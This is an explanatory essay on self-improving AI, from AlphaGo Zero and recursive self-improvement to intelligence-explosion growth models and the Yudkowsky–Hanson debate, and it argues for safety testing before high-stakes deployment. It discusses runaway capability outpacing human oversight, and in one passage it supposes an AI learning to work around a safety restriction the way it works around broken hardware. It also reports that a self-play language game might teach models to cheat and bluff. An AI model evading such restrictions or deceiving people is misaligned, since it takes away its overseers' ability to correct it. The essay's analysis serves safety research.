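# AI that improves without human data and quickly surpasses people: the case for safety measures before high-stakes deployment

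## The argument and the ideas it depends on

Most AI systems in wide use learned first from text, pictures, worked answers and ratings of replies that people had produced. Some systems learn from their own attempts instead. Each attempt gets an automatic score, which the training program uses to adjust the system so that it does better next time. A few such systems have surpassed the best people at a task after a short period of training. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go.

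A safety argument has grown up around these cases. In its plainest form, a system that teaches itself may become better than people at something important before anyone has found out whether it is safe, and once it is better than they are, finding out may be beyond them. So they had better find out first. Laid out in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. Human examples set no upper limit on a system that generates its own training experience.
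2. Such a system can pass human level within one training run, faster than people can assess it.
3. Gains of this kind will reach tasks where errors are grave.
4. People cannot reliably check or correct a system that outperforms them.

Therefore people must establish that such a system is safe before they deploy it.

Short names are handier than numbers, so call these the ceiling, speed, reach and oversight premises.

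### The terms

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which actions that led to higher reward become more likely. People learn to use an unfamiliar shower in a similar way. They turn the tap, turn it back a little if the water is too hot, and after a few mornings go straight to the right place. They learn this only from the temperature of the water, without anyone showing them the correct setting.

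In self-play, a system produces its own opponents or problems and learns from the results, much as a person can play chess alone by turning the board round after each move. The opponents or problems become more challenging as the system improves, whereas a fixed set of exercises, however large, eventually becomes too easy.

A verifier is a procedure that automatically scores an answer or outcome. A combination lock is an example, since it opens only on the right number, however the person found it. The rules of Go, a code interpreter, and a program that checks mathematical proofs can all serve as verifiers for AI systems.

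Transfer is how much getting better at one task improves performance on another. For example, skill at squash helps a person learn tennis faster, but it doesn't help them prepare a tax return.

High-stakes deployment means use in a setting where a single failure can cause grave or irreversible harm. Mixing up one order in a thousand is acceptable for a waiter but dangerous for a pharmacist. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, define such a setting by a measure of average performance on the intended task and a notion of catastrophic failure that the system must avoid in use. A system that performs well on average can still fail catastrophically, because a rare failure may never appear in training, where it could be corrected. Close inspection is also laborious. Ziegler and colleagues imagine people examining a few tens of thousands of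 outputs during training, when the deployed system will produce hundreds of millions.

"Learning without human data" means that the system trains with no human examples, though people still write the rules, the goal and the program. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a review of contests between people and game-playing programs, reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's objection that AlphaGo Zero was no blank slate, since it could not have learned for itself either the rules of Go or the method of searching through possible moves. "Superhuman" means only that a system gets better results than the best people on a stated task under stated conditions, and Canaan and colleagues doubt that any conditions make the comparison completely fair.

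### Two kinds of self-improvement

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "self-improvement" in two senses. In the first, training-loop self-improvement, a system gets better at a task by learning from its own attempts, under a learning method that stays fixed. AlphaGo Zero, for example, got better at Go by learning from its finished games, using a procedure that people had written and that did not change during training.

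Recursive self-improvement is a different process, in which AI systems improve the methods, code or designs behind later AI systems, which then do the same for their successors. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, compares it to a family tree. Someone asks a current AI to create a better one, its child, and then asks that child to create another. Each generation might also revise what counts as "better", which is one reason later descendants could differ a good deal from the first. Recursion is closer to a piano school whose graduates rewrite the teaching method for the next intake than to a pianist who practises every evening, as in a training loop.

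A fixed learning procedure produced AlphaGo Zero, a very strong Go player. Canaan and colleagues found a press article that confused this with an AI creating another AI. Its headline asked why Elon Musk was afraid of AlphaGo Zero, and its writer said the program had created "its own AI which was as smart as itself if not smarter", then wondered about uses in the defence industry.

Confusing a training loop with recursive self-improvement makes each seem to have the other's most alarming feature. A training loop can be very fast, but it works only on the task it is given. Recursive self-improvement has no such obvious limit, but each cycle includes designing, building and training a new system, and the hours a Go program spent in training can't be used to estimate how long that takes.

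Recursive self-improvement also does not require a single machine that rewrites itself. A report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford, identified automating AI research and development as the most direct path to runaway progress, with "no natural role" for self-transforming agents. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. The line between ordinary engineering and recursive self-improvement is also unsettled. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes using AI to improve AI as a longstanding practice, and raises alarm only about AI that controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) argues that the field lacks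 even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

The four premises are about training loops. Recursion is a second way to support the speed premise, and it needs its own evidence.

### Support for the premises, and doubts about them

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning research, make the fullest recent case for the ceiling premise in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They point out that when a human expert rates an action before its consequences are known, the system cannot discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. They propose taking the reward from the environment instead, such as exam results for a tutoring program or resting heart rate and sleep for a fitness assistant. This removes one ceiling, but others may remain, such as the quality of the score, the realism of the simulator or the supply of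 computing power. People sometimes cite the premise as if those limits had been removed too.

The speed premise is much older. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes checkers programs that from time to time reconsidered how much weight to give each feature of a position, based on games already won and lost. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, worried less about the machine's strength than about the slowness of the people in charge of it. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they get no information about where their limbs are. He wrote that if a machine runs faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off."

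Silver and Sutton suggest that AI may improve more slowly outside games because experience in the physical world can't be rushed. Nobody can complete a drug trial overnight, however well designed the drug is. They call this a possible "natural brake" on self-improvement. It would not slow a system whose whole task is done on a computer.

Gains can reach dangerous tasks by two routes, and the reach premise is easier to defend when they are considered separately. One is transfer, where a skill learned in a harmless setting also works in a dangerous one. Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing agents of the 2010s did not transfer from simulation, with its closed problems and exact rewards, to open-ended reality. The other is a human decision to build a training environment for the dangerous task, or to use the system for it without one. Wiener expected this in warfare. No one could train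 a machine on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use a war game, and if the game's scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. Zittrain observes that organisations are already building general AI systems into the movement of money, the routing of aircraft and the deployment of armed forces. This second route needs no transfer, although a system deployed this way may well perform badly, which is a different danger.

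The argument's conclusion depends on the premise about oversight. Wiener granted that people may always come to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but argued that they may do so too late. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy, makes a modern version of this point in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*. He says that engineers become "rubber stamps" when they cannot check the work of AI agents in time, and that a good measure of oversight would be how long they take to notice a problem and see how serious it is. Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting on their own over long periods leave fewer openings for people to step in, and that moving away from human ways of thinking may make systems harder to interpret. But they hope that people can correct a faulty reward bit by bit, as signs of concern appear. This can work only if the faults are small enough to survive and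 develop slowly enough for people to notice them.

A more awkward objection is that the premises conflict with one another. Self-generated training works best where there is a good verifier, which people can use too. They can see that a Go program won without understanding how it plays. So the systems with the strongest case for having surpassed human ability seem to be the easiest to check. The reply is that a verifier can omit things that matter. Wiener's war machine gets a perfect score while causing harm that the score doesn't count. I see no way to settle this in general, because it depends on how much of what matters the score captures, which varies from task to task.

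The oversight premise also creates a difficulty for the conclusion, because if people cannot check a system that outperforms them, it is unclear how they would establish its safety in advance. Testing before deployment does give people time, limit the damage the system can do, and let them repeat a trial that went wrong. But the approach of Ziegler and colleagues assumes that, at least during training, some oversight process can recognise a catastrophe in any new example. That assumption would be false if the oversight premise held without exception, including during training.

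### The weak form and the strong form

The weak form of the argument is that each such system should be tested and contained before it is put to dangerous use. This depends on the oversight premise and on a mild form of the reach premise, that somebody intends to use the system where errors are grave. It does not require the system to surpass people within days or to be good at everything. The ceiling and speed premises explain why self-training systems deserve particular care, since a test of last month's version is poor evidence about a version that has kept training. But even if both premises were false, a system no cleverer than its operators could act too fast for them to follow, as Wiener noted. *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), an opinion piece in the Mail & Guardian, reaches much the same rule from worries about recursion, and calls for capability tests, staged attacks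 and independent audits of high-impact systems before deployment.

The strong form of the argument is a forecast that a general system could surpass people at everything within days. It requires demanding versions of all four premises. There must be a usable source of reward in every field, the gains must come in all fields almost at once, and they must extend to dangerous tasks whether or not anyone chose to train for those. The forecast can therefore be no more likely than its least likely premise. If it is right, a system could become dangerous partway through training. A check just before deployment would then come too late, so precautions would be needed before and during the training run.

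Some people are trying to build what the strong form describes. Silver left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* reports that his goal is an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company is valued at $5 billion and uses the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. Investment on that scale is evidence of intent and of some investors' confidence, but it is hardly evidence that the goal is feasible.

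Both forms also depend on a judgement that the four premises leave out, that taking precautions before release is better than fixing problems afterwards. Zittrain once defended the opposite approach, which he called the procrastination principle, and he credits it with the internet and Wikipedia. He is much less certain that it suits AI. He also reports a sceptic's objection that applies particularly to the strong form: defining superintelligence as something able to outwit people makes the oversight premise true by definition, but does not show whether such a system will exist.

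### A statement from 2024

Researchers have made the argument about their own work. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained two language models on a word game. The attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unawares, while the defender tries to guess it. Each model plays against a copy of itself, and a simple check for the word decides who won, so the set-up combines self-play with a verifier. The researchers hoped that training on the game would improve the models' general reasoning.

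In their remarks on broader impacts, Cheng and colleagues wrote that language models were getting closer to an "AlphaGo Zero moment", when self-play on a particular language task would let them quickly surpass people without supervision. They expected that a variety of such games could help models surpass people comprehensively, and they called for urgent work on the safety of "super-AIs". They also warned that the game might teach models to cheat and bluff, and acknowledged that they had not adequately studied whether it had.

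This is now a historical document. The models had about 7 and 13 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of 2026. They had first learned the game by imitating GPT-4, a larger model trained on human text, so the comparison with AlphaGo Zero is loose. The statement is useful because it shows the structure of the argument. Cheng and colleagues took the ceiling and speed premises from Go and supplied the reach premise by proposing more games. They gave no argument for the oversight premise.

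### Which evidence bears on which premise

Games with fixed rules are the cleanest test of the ceiling premise and of speed under ideal conditions, because the verifier is perfect and practice is easy to generate. They barely test reach. Experiments on language models extend the ceiling question to tasks where the score is less exact and the system has already been trained on human text. Theoretical work mainly concerns speed, and identifies the conditions under which improvement would accelerate or level off. Measurements of AI doing AI research test speed by the recursive route.

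Researchers can test reach by checking whether a gain carries over to a different task, and whether a system trained in a simulator still works on a physical machine. Physical trials also provide evidence about speed, because they show how much of the learning has to happen in real time. Oversight is harder to test with this evidence, because a system's score against human experts does not show whether those experts could have caught its mistakes. To test that, researchers have to plant faults or wait for real ones, and record how many the reviewers find and how long they take.

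## Theoretical arguments about how fast self-improvement could go

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that AI could speed up its own progress goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Most of the paper is about memory and meaning, but it became famous for a single paragraph in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better ones. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", he wrote, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

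The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes more of the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good went on to call the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He had noticed the oversight problem, and he dealt with it by making docility a condition of his claim. He also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century, but none did.

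Good's paragraph, which an article in Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", is elegant but incomplete as a proof, because "better" could mean better by any amount. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, the next improvement is 2.5%, and so on. Every step Good described takes place, but the machines never become more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires the improvements to stay the same size or the time between them to shrink, and Good gave no reason to expect either.

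Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, later restated Good's argument in these terms. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he asks what return a mind gets from using its thinking to improve that thinking, and calls this an open problem. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" for the same reason in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They find that even an AI that does all AI research by itself need not cause an explosion if good ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something else it needs.

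### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Good was writing about recursive self-improvement. The best-known later dispute over his conclusion turned on a training loop, that of AlphaGo Zero.

From 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about what they called "foom", a rise in one AI's abilities so fast that it leaves the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky expected this to take weeks or hours. Hanson agreed that machine intelligence would make the economy grow much faster, but he expected the growth to spread over many systems and companies that traded with one another. He thought an AI with broad abilities would need a huge stock of accumulated knowledge and many special-purpose parts, more than any one project could produce.

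Yudkowsky returned to the dispute in 2017 with *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*. AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman strength at Go after three days of self-play, with a simpler design than earlier versions and no human games to learn from. People had spent centuries working out opening patterns and tactics, yet DeepMind's program got stronger when DeepMind stopped giving it that knowledge. Yudkowsky argued that this should not have happened if a lack of accumulated knowledge were what holds AI back. DeepMind also had not needed a market of outside suppliers to provide the parts.

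Yudkowsky's original case for foom, a very rapid rise in AI capability, rested mostly on AI that improves itself. But in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any of them, and people did all the redesigning. He concluded that foom-like gains do not require self-improvement.

He expected the reply that Go is a closed system with fixed rules, and answered that people had all the information they needed about the same system and still took centuries. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a program can play far more games in three days than a person can in a lifetime. Comparing only the time taken therefore exaggerates the difference in learning ability. The case does show that a computer can gain a great deal of experience in a short time when that experience is easy to produce. It doesn't show what would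 happen when each trial takes a week and requires a laboratory.

Hanson replied that he had never doubted fast progress on narrow tasks. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of computer science's many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He argued that most real problems need complicated combinations of many tools, and that most of the work is managing that complexity. He saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last tool anyone would need. He also said that progress averaged over all fields had been slow, and that at past rates human-level AI might be centuries away.

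A drawback of Hanson's position is that it is compatible with any number of narrow successes. Yudkowsky complained about this and asked his opponents to write down their assumption that the world is full of facts an AI cannot learn quickly, so that everyone could watch for evidence against it.

The language models that followed are a better test because they are general. One fairly simple design, the transformer, can translate, write programs and answer legal questions, whereas on Hanson's view a system that did all of these should have had many specialised parts. Yudkowsky later said that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had generalised more widely from a simpler design than even he had argued for. But language models use enormous amounts of human knowledge and computing power, and on his view such a system should have needed little of either. During the debate he had guessed that a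 mind about as clever as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996.

The most detailed later assessment is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written about fifteen years after the debate began. It checks the published record for predictions that events had since tested, and finds that Yudkowsky did better on two of them. He had dismissed Cyc, a project to type facts about the world into a database by hand, and he had expected AI to arrive before anyone could scan a human brain and run it on a computer. Hanson did better on whether improvements would spread easily from one AI project to another, and on the importance of computing power. The essay finds no clear statement in the debate of Yudkowsky's claim about simple designs. On the value of human knowledge, it leans towards Hanson but finds the original predictions too vague to declare a winner. Overall,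 it puts Hanson slightly ahead.

Some readers disagreed in the comments. One wrote that companies mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse little, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. Another thought Yudkowsky clearly won on general designs and short timelines, and Hanson on computing power and heavy investment.

What Hanson got right matters more for the speed premise. A clever design can spread within hours, but text has to exist before a model can learn from it, and chips have to be manufactured. If broad ability needs large amounts of both, one system is less likely to surpass the rest of the world within days. However, Hanson's estimate of centuries now looks much too long, and the assessment dates from a time when the leading language models still learned mainly by imitating human text.

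### The case that experience will outgrow human data

Silver and Sutton argue that the period of relying on human text is ending. They say this text helped AI get started but cannot improve it much further in mathematics, programming and science. Developers have used up most of the high-quality text, or soon will, and it does not contain proofs that nobody has found yet. Silver and Sutton also write that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurement to support this.

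Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more, a thousand times as many, by trial and error, using a proof checker to verify them, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This suggests a compromise between Yudkowsky and Hanson, in which an AI needs human knowledge at the start but less of it later. However, AlphaProof had a perfect checker, and most of the tasks Hanson had in mind have none.

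Silver and Sutton also expect such systems to stop reasoning in human terms. They suggest that an AI that had learned to think from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits living in things, and one that had learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People improved on each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and an AI that only imitates people will inherit the mistakes they still make.

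"Welcome to the Era of Experience" lists job losses among the dangers and says that agents which act alone for long periods require "a high bar of trust and responsibility". It also argues that learning from experience could make AI safer in some respects. A fixed system may fail when its surroundings change, whereas one that keeps learning could adapt to a pandemic or work round broken hardware. Such a system might also notice that its behaviour upsets people, and change it. A faulty reward could be corrected bit by bit. For example, if an AI were told to make paperclips, people could adjust its goal well before it had turned the Earth's resources into paperclips. The paper adds that nothing guarantees a perfect result.

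The ability to adapt also carries a risk that they do not discuss. A system that has learned to work around broken hardware may also learn to work around a safety restriction, since both stop it from finishing its task. People can adjust the paperclip maker's goal in time only if it improves slowly enough, and that depends on how quickly improvement can build on itself, a question that Good left out.

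### A model of growth

Economists and computer scientists have tried to answer this with a simple equation. Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given set of chips can do when running it. Suppose that AI does all the research on improving S. Then

dS/dt = θ·S^(1+k)

The left side is the speed at which software improves. The constant θ (theta) sets the starting pace, and k compares the returns to research with the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Better software means more research, which raises k, but people and machines find the easy ideas first, which lowers it. If the two effects balance, k is zero.

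Dividing both sides by S gives the proportional growth rate, θ·S^k. Each time S doubles, this rate changes by a factor of 2^k, so the next doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the last one. Everything else follows from that. Take a first doubling of 12 months, and compare three values of k:

| Months needed | k = 0.5 | k = 0 | k = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
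| Third doubling | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| First ten doublings together | 40 | 120 | 898 |

With k at zero, growth is exponential, like money at a fixed rate of interest. With k at −0.5, software keeps improving forever, but ten doublings take about 75 years. With k at 0.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 8.5, 6, 4.2 and so on, and infinitely many of them take a total of 12 / (1 − 2^(−0.5)), or about 41 months. Taken literally, the equation implies that software becomes infinitely good within that time.

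Even in this case, early progress is not especially fast. The first doubling to take less than a week is the thirteenth, about 40 months in, when software is already about 4,000 times as good as it was at the start. So anyone who expects a system to surpass people within days by this route is relying on the last part of the curve, where the equation is least trustworthy.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord explains where k comes from. He writes that many recent models start from a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory, two effects slow research down. First, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate work and get in each other's way. Ord calls this "stepping on toes", and it is measured by λ (lambda), a number that is at most 1. Second, later ideas are harder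 to find than earlier ones, as in a pond where the easy fish have already been caught. The number β (beta) measures this "fishing out".

If the researchers were human, their numbers would not rise just because software improved, and fishing out would eventually slow progress. But doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. When Ord puts this into Jones's equation, the exponent on software becomes 1 + λ − β, so k is λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.3, for example, k is 0.5. Doubling the AI workforce then multiplies research output by 1.74, and harder problems reduce that by about a fifth. Growth is therefore 1.41 times as fast, so if the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 8.5 months.

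Fishing out, in which researchers use up the easier ideas, is already visible in AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions two gains that came from good ideas and that nobody can make again. Researchers learned to remove duplicated text from the web pages they train models on, and they worked out the right balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data.

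Another difficulty is that, in models of this kind, doubling S means only that the same chips can do twice as much work of the same quality. Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. A thousand times as many competent researchers could achieve a great deal, but they might still miss what one much cleverer researcher would see. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he says that nobody has properly modelled an intelligence explosion, partly because nobody agrees how to measure intelligence.

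### Why the curve must break before infinity

Nothing physical becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes software would. People usually take the equation to hold for a while and then fail, just as an exponential curve describes bacteria multiplying in a dish until they run out of food. Software may also have an upper limit, set by the least computing that a task can take. If that limit is far away, the equation could still describe an enormous range of improvement before it fails.

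Ord's own objection is that the equation treats improvement as continuous, whereas AI improves in steps, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test each new version before it can help with the next. He calls the length of a step the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of steps fit into any period. Each step adds a finite amount, so the total improvement in that period is finite, however large the steps become.

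Self-improvement could reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist who wrote about the subject in 1985. AI systems doing research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings finishes in four years. If each step instead took two years divided by its number in the sequence (two years, one year, eight months, six months and so on), the total time would grow without limit and the speed would never become infinite. No real laboratory could follow the first schedule for long, because training a model and making a chip both take some minimum time.

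With a fixed generation time, progress no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but it can still grow faster than any exponential, because each version can improve on the last by a larger factor. Ord considers this the default outcome if progress accelerates at all. In the example with k at 0.5, the ninth doubling should take about three weeks. If each new version takes at least a month, progress that fast requires more than one doubling in a single release.

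A minimum generation time gives people trying to supervise the process a dependable interval to test each version. But the larger the jump between versions, the less they can learn from the previous one. Ord warns that big jumps would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.

### Whether a shortage of chips would hold research back

The equation also holds only if research consists entirely of thinking. AI research also needs experiments, because researchers usually have to train a model with an idea to find out whether it works, and training takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models.

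Suppose a project takes ten days of thinking and ten days of running experiments. Researchers who think infinitely fast could cut it from twenty days to ten, but no further. If AI research is like this, a growing number of AI systems doing research would end up waiting for the same machines. In economists' terms, thinking and computing power would be gross complements, which means that a lot more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with bus drivers and buses. Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the objection that limited computing power will hold back self-improvement depends on whether the two are complements. If they are, self-improvement slows to a stop, but it need not if clever thinking can replace experiments.

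Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and keep progress accelerating. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In reply to the concern about experiments, they argue that better software also reduces the computing experiments need, as past improvements in algorithms have done for both experiments and training runs. In the example above, an improvement that halves the computing per experiment would cut the ten days of experiments to five with no new chips.

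This is a good reply, but history supports it less than it seems to. Those improvements came while companies were rapidly buying chips, and Cunningham and colleagues observe that progress in algorithms has depended on growing computing power in the past. Nobody has seen how fast algorithms improve when the number of chips stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a finding that efficiency has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. If some ideas work only at large scale, researchers cannot test them on small models, and the experiments that matter most will still need a lot of computing power.

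Researchers could in principle settle the matter by measuring how far companies replace one input with the other when prices change. Whitfill and Wu tried this, but Cunningham and colleagues judge the findings inconclusive. Evidence from human researchers may also be a poor guide, because an AI with better judgement than any person might choose its experiments so well that it needed far fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues think too little is known about the returns to intelligence to say what would happen.

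Another reply is that the supply of chips would not stay fixed. In what they describe as a rough research note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a feedback loop in software from two in hardware, where AI helps to design better chips or to produce more of them. Revenue creates another loop, since better AI earns more money to pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues regard this as plainly happening already, but they expect such loops to be slower than the software loop. A company can install new software everywhere in a day, while a chip factory takes years to build. If chips are the limit, progress could still accelerate, but only as fast as construction and manufacturing allow, and outsiders could more easily see an AI company's plans.

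Chips are the most discussed possible limit, but there are others. AI may remain poor at some part of research, such as judging which problems are worth working on, which would make human researchers the scarce input. Good training data could run short. AI may also speed up only some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a program with two necessary parts that each use half of its computing power. If AI improves only one part, the whole program can become at most twice as efficient, even if that part ends up needing no computing power at all. They call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time, as though k were positive, and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other part.

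They expect the biggest gains where it is easy to check whether a change has worked, such as making a finished model run faster. It is harder to check whether a new kind of model is better. Training loops are also limited by their need for a good verifier, so recursive self-improvement might be just as uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could get better quickly at improving algorithms, mathematics and programming, but much more slowly at the other work that people pay for. Such rapid but uneven progress would support the premise about speed and leave the premise about reach in doubt.

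### The sign and size of k

We can work out from theory what follows from each value of k, but not which value is right, and a small change in the assumptions can determine whether progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues add up the separate routes by which better algorithms lead to further improvements, and progress accelerates when the total is above 1. Here, k is that total minus 1. As an invented example, suppose that the direct route contributes 0.7, that a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The indirect route then contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the total is 1.1 and k is 0.1. Reasoning alone can't establish whether the last figure is 0.8 or 0.5, but if it were 0.5, the total would be 0.95 and k would be slightly negative.

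The size of k matters as much as its sign, although the equation predicts an explosion whenever k is above zero. When k is 0.5, software improves about a thousandfold in 40 months. The same improvement takes seven and a half years when k is 0.1, which also counts as an explosion, and about fourteen years when k is −0.1. During the first doubling or two, an observer could easily mistake either of these slower cases for ordinary exponential growth. Institutions that test and regulate AI might keep up in both slower cases but fail to when k is 0.5.

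k may also change over time. It could be positive while AI works through the problems it is good at, turn negative when chips run short, and recover when new factories open. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from a rough calculation that the loop is currently below the threshold but getting stronger. To improve the estimate, they ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and chips, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI on their own research.

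## Experiments in games with fixed rules

Long before AlphaGo Zero, Gerald Tesauro of IBM tested TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that had learned by playing itself. In 1991 and 1992, it played over a hundred games against some of the world's best players. Its last version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. Canaan and colleagues write that TD-Gammon also changed how people play. After some opening rolls, it avoided the risky move that experts favoured. Later computer analysis confirmed its choice, which is now standard.

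TD-Gammon gave the ceiling premise some support 25 years before AlphaGo Zero. But it used features of the position that people had designed, and it roughly equalled the champions without clearly passing them.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes the stones on the board and the recent moves as input. It outputs a list p of probabilities, one for every possible move, and a number v that forecasts the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. DeepMind started the network with random settings, so both outputs were useless at first.

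The search then improves on the network's proposal by looking ahead. For each move in training it runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, asks the network to evaluate it, and passes the answer back up the line. At each step on the way down, the search picks the move with the highest total of Q and U. Q is the average evaluation found so far after that move. U is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had little attention:

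U = c · P · √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the probability the network gave the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, 90 of them to move A and 4 to move B. The network gave A a probability of 0.6 and B only 0.05. A's bonus is 0.6 × 10 / 91, or about 0.07, and B's is 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 0.10. If A's average evaluation is 0.30 and B's is 0.28, the search tries B next. The program can therefore find a good move even if the network initially gave it a low probability.

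When the search stops, the program converts the visits into probabilities, π. A move that received 1,120 of the 1,600 visits gets 0.7. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves at random with these probabilities, so that its games differ from one another. After that it plays the most visited move. The game ends when both sides pass, when one side resigns a clearly lost position, or after 722 moves. The rules determine the winner, and each position gets a result, z, of +1 if the winner was to move and −1 otherwise.

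Finally, DeepMind's training procedure adjusts the network towards both results, the search's probabilities and the actual winner. It does this by making the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises bad forecasts. If the player to move went on to win, the term is 0.64 for a forecast of 0.2 but only 0.01 for a forecast of 0.9. The middle term penalises the network for giving low probability to moves that the search rated highly. If the search gives three legal moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network had proposed 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the term is about 1.15. It would have been about 0.80, its minimum, if the network had proposed the same probabilities as the search. In the last term, θ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers, and c, set at 0.0001, is a different constant from the c in the search.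 This term discourages extreme values of θ, which helps to stop the network from memorising its training games.

The training loop keeps improving the network because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Training brings the network's initial move choices closer to those the search needed 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from these better choices. Similarly, a person who slowly works through a tactic many times will eventually see it at a glance, and can use the time saved to look further ahead. To keep the program from getting worse, DeepMind tested a new version after every 1,000 training steps in 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced the best version only if the new one won more than 55% of them.

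### The results in Go

The program played 4.9 million games against itself in the main run, which lasted about three days without human intervention. After three hours, it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours, it had learned the fundamentals of territory and of which groups of stones can survive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. It learned very late about "ladders", which are long capturing sequences, though human players learn them in their first lessons.

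For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's, to imitate expert human moves. It learned faster at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had trained for several months and defeated the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. After 72 hours, DeepMind played the two programs against each other under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100–0. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips, known as TPUs, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

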